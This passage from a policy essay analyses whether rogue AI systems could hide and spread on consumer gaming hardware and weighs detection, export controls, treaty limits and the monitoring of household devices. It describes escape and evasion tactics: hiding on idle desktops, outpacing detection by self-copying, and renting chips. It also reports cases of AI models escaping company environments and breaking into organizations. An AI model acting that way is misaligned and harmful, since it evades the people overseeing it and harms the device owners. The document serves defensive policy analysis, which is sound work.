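The owner of a consumer device might notice that it had become slow or hot and switch it off. This is a serious obstacle to a rogue AI hiding on phones, but a gaming desktop that sits idle most of the day is a better hiding place. If the desktop's graphics card drew 300 watts around the clock, it would use about 216 kilowatt-hours a month, which would cost $37 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Some owners would notice the increase on their electricity bill, and others would attribute it to air conditioning.

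Air and colleagues list other signs, including large file transfers, unusual graphics activity and network scanning, but few households look for any of these. The file for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter is only about 14 GB, smaller than many games.

Owners don't have to catch every copy, though. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a population of agents survives if it makes new copies faster than people remove old ones. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. If copies last that long on average and each makes a new one every nine days, the population doubles in about two months. A moderate improvement in detection that cut the average lifetime to five days would instead make the population halve in about eight days.

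Microsoft, Apple and Google can send security updates to most of the world's PCs and phones, and one update that detects a rogue system could remove thousands of copies at once. This is probably a better defense than relying on owners to notice the copies. It wouldn't be perfect, because copies can differ in how they are set up, many old devices no longer get updates, and a rogue system might use the same model files that hobbyists have downloaded for ordinary purposes.

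Some owners might also be content to leave an agent running. Someone who installed it voluntarily or earned money from it would have little reason to look closely at what it did.

### Whose computers are they?

Only the consumer devices that a rogue system controls should count toward its computing power. If consumer devices make up 4% of all AI computing power and a rogue system controls 1% of them, it has 0.04% of the total. Legitimate owners have the other 99% of the devices and can use them for defense.

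A model running on a laptop can check private files for signs of an attack without sending them to a company. Idle NPUs would suit this work because they use little power. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. Defenders also have legitimate access and don't need to hide, which should make their copies much easier to install and maintain. But they have to protect nearly every machine, while an attacker needs only some.

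Not all data-center capacity is available for defense either. Most of it is used to answer customers' questions or train models, or is idle until paid work arrives. In the earlier example, if defenders could use only 0.1% of it instead of 1%, their advantage in 2026 would fall from 31:1 to about 3:1.

Rogue AI systems could even take over some of that capacity. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses METR's 2026 study of rogue deployments inside AI companies, argues that training rewards models for solving problems by any means they can find, and that this gives them a reason to seize more computing power. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI models were loose on the internet for several days before the company noticed. Anthropic then found that several Claude models had broken into three organizations from supposedly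 sealed test environments. If security teams at leading AI companies can miss such things for days, households will probably do worse. But a rogue system inside a data center would have far better hardware than it could assemble from homes.

A rogue system with a modest income could also rent data-center chips, and might never need a gaming card. The 27-billion-parameter model ran on a single chip that rents for $1–2 an hour, so $10,000 a month would pay for 7 to 14 of these chips running continuously.

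There are also data-center chips that only their owners can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If these are H100-equivalents, as the total suggests, they have more than half the computing power of the usable consumer pool. Most of them probably belong to ordinary smaller companies, but the figure shows that whether a chip is in a data center or a home is a poor guide to whether it is under legitimate or rogue control.

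### Export limits and treaty proposals

The United States limits exports of AI chips using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. An RTX 5090 does 419 trillion, so its TPP is 6,704.

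| Hardware or limit | TPP |
|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | About 3,600 |
| US license threshold for gaming cards going to China, set in 2023 | 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 |
| H100 | 15,824 |
| Upper limit for case-by-case licenses to China, January 2026 | 21,000 |
| 16 H100s | 253,184 |
| Limit on data-center access for Chinese companies, November 2026 | 12,000,000 |

The 2023 threshold falls between Nvidia's two best gaming cards, the RTX 5090 and the RTX 5080. Nvidia therefore made a weaker version of the RTX 5090 for China, the RTX 5090D V2, while the RTX 5080 remains outside the controls, as Asia Times reports. China reportedly blocked the weaker card in May 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026). Jon Peddie Research's *second best not good enough says china* mentions illegal sales of the full RTX 5090 at ¥91,999 (roughly $13,000), more than six times its US launch price.

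US policy on data-center chips moved in two directions during 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, began reviewing license applications for exports to China case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than any gaming card.

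In November, BIS tightened the rules on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million TPP of computing. That equals about 760 H100s or 1,800 RTX 5090s. The rule also added license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and removed an earlier category of controls on model weights.

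None of this does much about rogue AI. The rules aim to limit what Chinese companies can do. They restrict where companies may sell a card, but not what its owner may run on it. An RTX 5090 that Nvidia can't sell in Shanghai can go to a buyer in Texas, and a rogue system could run on it in either place.

Some treaty proposals would set limits much closer to consumer hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Measured by TPP, 38 RTX 5090s would exceed that limit, so a rule that counted gaming cards could apply to a large internet café. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that if inspectors want to know how people use a few dozen AI chips, they also have to make sure that nobody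 is secretly assembling 100 gaming cards.

Scher and colleagues would also require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Training Pluralis-8B took about 3.1 × 10²² operations, three times the approval threshold, on machines scattered around the world. Inspectors looking for large groups of chips in one place could easily have missed it.

Satellites wouldn't help at this scale. Koopmanschap and Barten find that cooling equipment usually reveals a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to conceal it. They can't rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 would escape detection if its owner were hiding it. Smaller sites are hard to spot even without concealment. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. A gaming card in a bedroom is far smaller than any of these,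 but Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips to later research.

### Should oversight reach consumer devices?

The case for extending oversight is that dangerous work requires less and less computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it from scratch. For Llama 3 8B, that is less than 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues propose requiring approval. If a seriously dangerous model could run on one gaming card, rules that ignored gaming cards would do almost nothing to solve the threshold problem.

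*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips, so that a chip could prove what it had been used for or block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. Including them would be expensive and disrupt trade, and no government could recall the cards people already own. Aarne and Petrie accept that some unregistered computing would remain, but expect the most powerful models to pose the greatest risks. This argument is good on the share reading, but much weaker for anyone who thinks a small model could do enough damage.

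The cost would be substantial but bearable. If the security hardware added 5% to the price of a $500 card, buyers would pay about $1.1 billion more a year at sales of 45 million cards. The slow replacement of old cards is a bigger difficulty. On the survival curve used for the card count, half of the cards sold in one year are still in use five years later, so old, unmonitored cards would remain common well into the 2030s.

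Privacy is the most serious objection. To tell a rogue agent from a legitimate one, monitoring software would probably have to examine what people do on their own computers, and it would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a rogue system controls 1,000 of the world's 170 million capable gaming cards. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce 900 correct alerts and about 170,000 false ones, so investigators would have to look into roughly 190 households for each hijacked card they found.

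A remote off switch would create a security risk of its own. A rogue AI system, or anyone else who gained control of the switch, could disable millions of computers at once, perhaps including those defenders were using.

For now, the case against monitoring households looks stronger. Governments could get some of the benefit by asking sellers to report unusually large orders of gaming cards and requiring manufacturers to provide security updates for longer. The reports would miss an AI system that hijacked cards one at a time, but the updates would help against it. Stricter measures would be much easier to justify if there were evidence that a model small enough to run on one gaming card could keep spreading against active defenders.
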